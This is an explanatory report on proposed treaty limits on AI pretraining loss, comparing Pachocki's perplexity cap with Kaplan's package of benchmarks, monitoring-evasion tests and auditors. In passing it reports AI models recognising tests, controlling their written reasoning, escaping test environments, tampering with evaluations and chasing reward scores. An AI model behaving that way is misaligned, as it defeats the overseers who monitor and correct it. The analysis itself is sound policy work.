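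Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's underlying intelligence, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities the model already has. His evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could converse fluently. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI gave its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before one, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results. If these figures use natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

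He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could bring a rush of discoveries in pretraining methods as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. Developers would therefore commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

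Pachocki lists four difficulties:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about.
- It misses advances made after pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss possible on a given text.

A loss limit is hard to convert into compute when the floor is unknown, because the same drop in loss can take very different amounts of compute. If the floor on OpenAI's test were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve the loss above it. If the floor were 0.40, the same step would remove only 22 per cent. Using the exponent of 0.178 from Besiroglu and colleagues, the step would take about 49 times as much compute with the first floor and about 4 times as much with the second. Both floors are invented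 and the exponent comes from different text, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

It is also unclear which capabilities a limit at a given perplexity would prevent. thezvi doesn't think the mathematical results prove that lower perplexity caused them, since much else was improving at the same time. thezvi also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity values.

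The main advantage of a loss limit for a treaty is that it wouldn't loosen as pretraining methods improved. A developer with a better method would reach the limit using less compute, and would have to stop there. Inspectors could follow the loss during the run and see it nearing the limit. But a limit as strict as MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to be much higher than 0.70. Llama 2-70B, trained just under that cap, has about the same capability score as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the equivalent limit is probably near 0.99.

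### The steep fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the later rate, a developer would reduce log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

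The comparison depends on the slow years as well as the fast one. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data. It is also unclear whether the graph corrects for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

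### Tokenizers, test sets and bits per byte

In the example, the model gave the whole text "The cat sat" a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.1, which is a total loss of 2.303. Suppose a second model also gives the text a probability of 0.1, but its tokenizer splits the text into four tokens. The two models predict the text equally well, but the second seems much better because its log-perplexity is 2.303/4, or 0.576, against 0.768 for the first.

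Bits per byte removes this effect by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

An ordinary English letter or space takes one byte of computer storage. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. "The cat sat" has 11 bytes, so both models score 2.303/(0.693 × 11), or 0.30.

GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's, which usually means fewer and longer tokens. If GPT-4o's tokenizer produced 5 per cent fewer tokens on OpenAI's test, its loss of 0.904 per token would be about 0.86 per GPT-4 token. Progress before 2026 would look faster, and the sevenfold acceleration would look smaller. The fall in loss during 2026 would remain if the recent models share a tokenizer.

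Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, its test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called this access a special case and suggested that other comparisons might need to use bits per byte and different test sets.

Bits per byte can't correct for the choice of text. OpenAI's test is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*), and a model trained mostly on code will do better on it than an equally good model trained mostly on prose. Pachocki says that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general ability, because of what they were trained on. Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so only the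 shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, as Kaplan notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A treaty body would need one secret test set with many kinds of text, and it would have to measure reference models on that set before negotiators could choose a loss limit.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to basing a limit on it because reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss. The figures he gives for OpenAI's models, reported by IT之家, show how large this effect can be.

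| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. These scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, which adds many private benchmarks, and they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

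The table is strong evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's view of pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the reasoning training that o3 had. With that training, GPT-4.5 might well have overtaken o3, in which case its lower loss was a sign of unused potential. An inspector would need capability scores to see what o3 could already do, and might need loss to see GPT-4.5's potential.

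Kaplan also invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. He warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger pretrained models do behave better, a loss limit could push developers toward models that behave worse. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes such results harder to interpret. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from Anthropic's reply that developers could use a pause to look for better training methods.

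Instead of a single loss threshold, Kaplan proposes a package:

- capability benchmarks such as the ECI, applied after all training;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research;
- outside auditors based inside the companies;
- a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

He accepts part of Pachocki's concern about monitoring. Stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when told to. But he thinks developers can still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen the monitoring models in proportion.

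The two proposals are closer than the public argument suggests, because Pachocki also wanted "other measurements" alongside perplexity. Kaplan's package is better suited to combined models, since auditors and capability tests can assess a system however its developer built it. But it would be harder to write into a treaty than a loss limit, which can be stated as a number, because governments would have to agree on what counts as evading a monitor and how much faster AI research may become.

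### Can developers game the number?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, examined a simple version of the proposal in which developers train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support it but prefer other ways of slowing development.

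They use a deliberately silly example to show how a developer could game the measure. A model could presumably remain highly capable without using the letter Z. But if it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss on those tokens, and therefore its average loss, would be infinite. Auditors would notice this at once, but subtler versions probably exist. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train a copy of the model briefly to reveal abilities the developer has hidden.

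Some cases might be ambiguous even with full access. A company could change its tokenizer, add data that happens to worsen perplexity, or train the model to predict several tokens at once instead of one, and any of these could be a legitimate research decision. Under a treaty, the accused would be a government with its own experts to defend the choice.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit stopped developers from using them in full. If somebody leaked or stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could catch up very quickly. They think further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build more capable systems without crossing the perplexity limit.

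Larsen and colleagues argue for adopting the limit anyway because it would buy time. A later burst of progress makes a delay harmful only if the burst does more damage than the extra time prevents, and it may never come if the limit lasts or developers lift it gradually. Auditors would probably catch blatant gaming, and developers could then amend the standard. Larsen and colleagues would be much more favourable if the proposal also restricted the build-up of unused methods. They regard comparison between companies as a minor problem, since a reasonable third party could make a shared test set fairly easily. That seems right for companies in one country, but rival governments would find it harder to agree on who should write the test and keep it secret.

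### Merges, ensembles and students

Pachocki's proposal doesn't mention combined models, so its effect on them must be inferred from the definition of loss and from the experiments on merging, ensembles and distillation.

A merge is the easiest to measure because it is a single model that assigns probabilities to tokens like any other. Running 10 million tokens through the 70-billion-parameter merge in case A would take 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than half an hour on one H100 at its rated speed. Inspectors wouldn't need to know how many copies were merged.

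The merged model's loss might not look alarming. Under the scaling law with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a single run using all of case A's 1.84 × 10^24 FLOP would have a loss only about 0.02 lower than the base model's. Inspectors could detect that difference with a large test set, but only if its text covered the right subjects. If just one of the ten copies had trained on code, a code test like OpenAI's would reveal little about the other nine. Averaging can also make general prediction worse. In the Branch-Train-Merge experiments, the plain average of eight specialists had a log-perplexity 0.24 higher than a single model's. Inspectors would therefore do better to set separate limits for different kinds of text, and to test the source models as well as the merge.

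Inspectors can calculate a loss for the ensemble in case B only if they can average its members' probabilities for the same next token. They need access to those probabilities and either a shared tokenizer or a conversion to common units. The ensemble could then break a limit that every member obeyed. If ten models each had a log-perplexity of 0.71 and averaging lowered it by 0.02, the ensemble would be at 0.69, below a limit of 0.70. Anyone with the ten models could cause this violation by writing a short program to average their probabilities.

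Models with different tokenizers can still each assign a probability to a whole passage, and inspectors could average these probabilities. But the average would miss the benefit of combining the models. With ten models and a 1,000-token passage, the resulting loss per token can't be lower than the best model's, and is at most ln 10/1,000, or 0.0023, higher. Systems that vote on finished answers or use a checker have no such loss to measure, because they choose among answers and produce no probability for the next token of a test document. A loss limit could therefore apply only to the individual models in such a system.

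How useful the measure is for a student depends on what the teacher passes on. In case C, the old teacher would probably lower the student's loss on general text only slightly. A loss limit works well here because the student would count as only slightly better than a model trained without a teacher, regardless of the teacher's own compute.

Reasoning is the serious gap in a limit on pretraining loss, because models can learn it after pretraining. DeepSeek's student models learned to reason from R1's answers this way, so the limit would apply to their base models, whose loss was fixed before this training began. Measuring the loss of the finished students instead would probably help little. GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability, and training on a teacher's reasoning teaches much the same skill as the reinforcement learning used to train o3.

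A student could even look weaker than it is. Models such as Phi-4 learn largely from text written by other models, and may predict ordinary human writing less well than their abilities would suggest. Developers can also mix reasoning examples into pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between training phases. A treaty that limited only base models would therefore have to define where pretraining ends.
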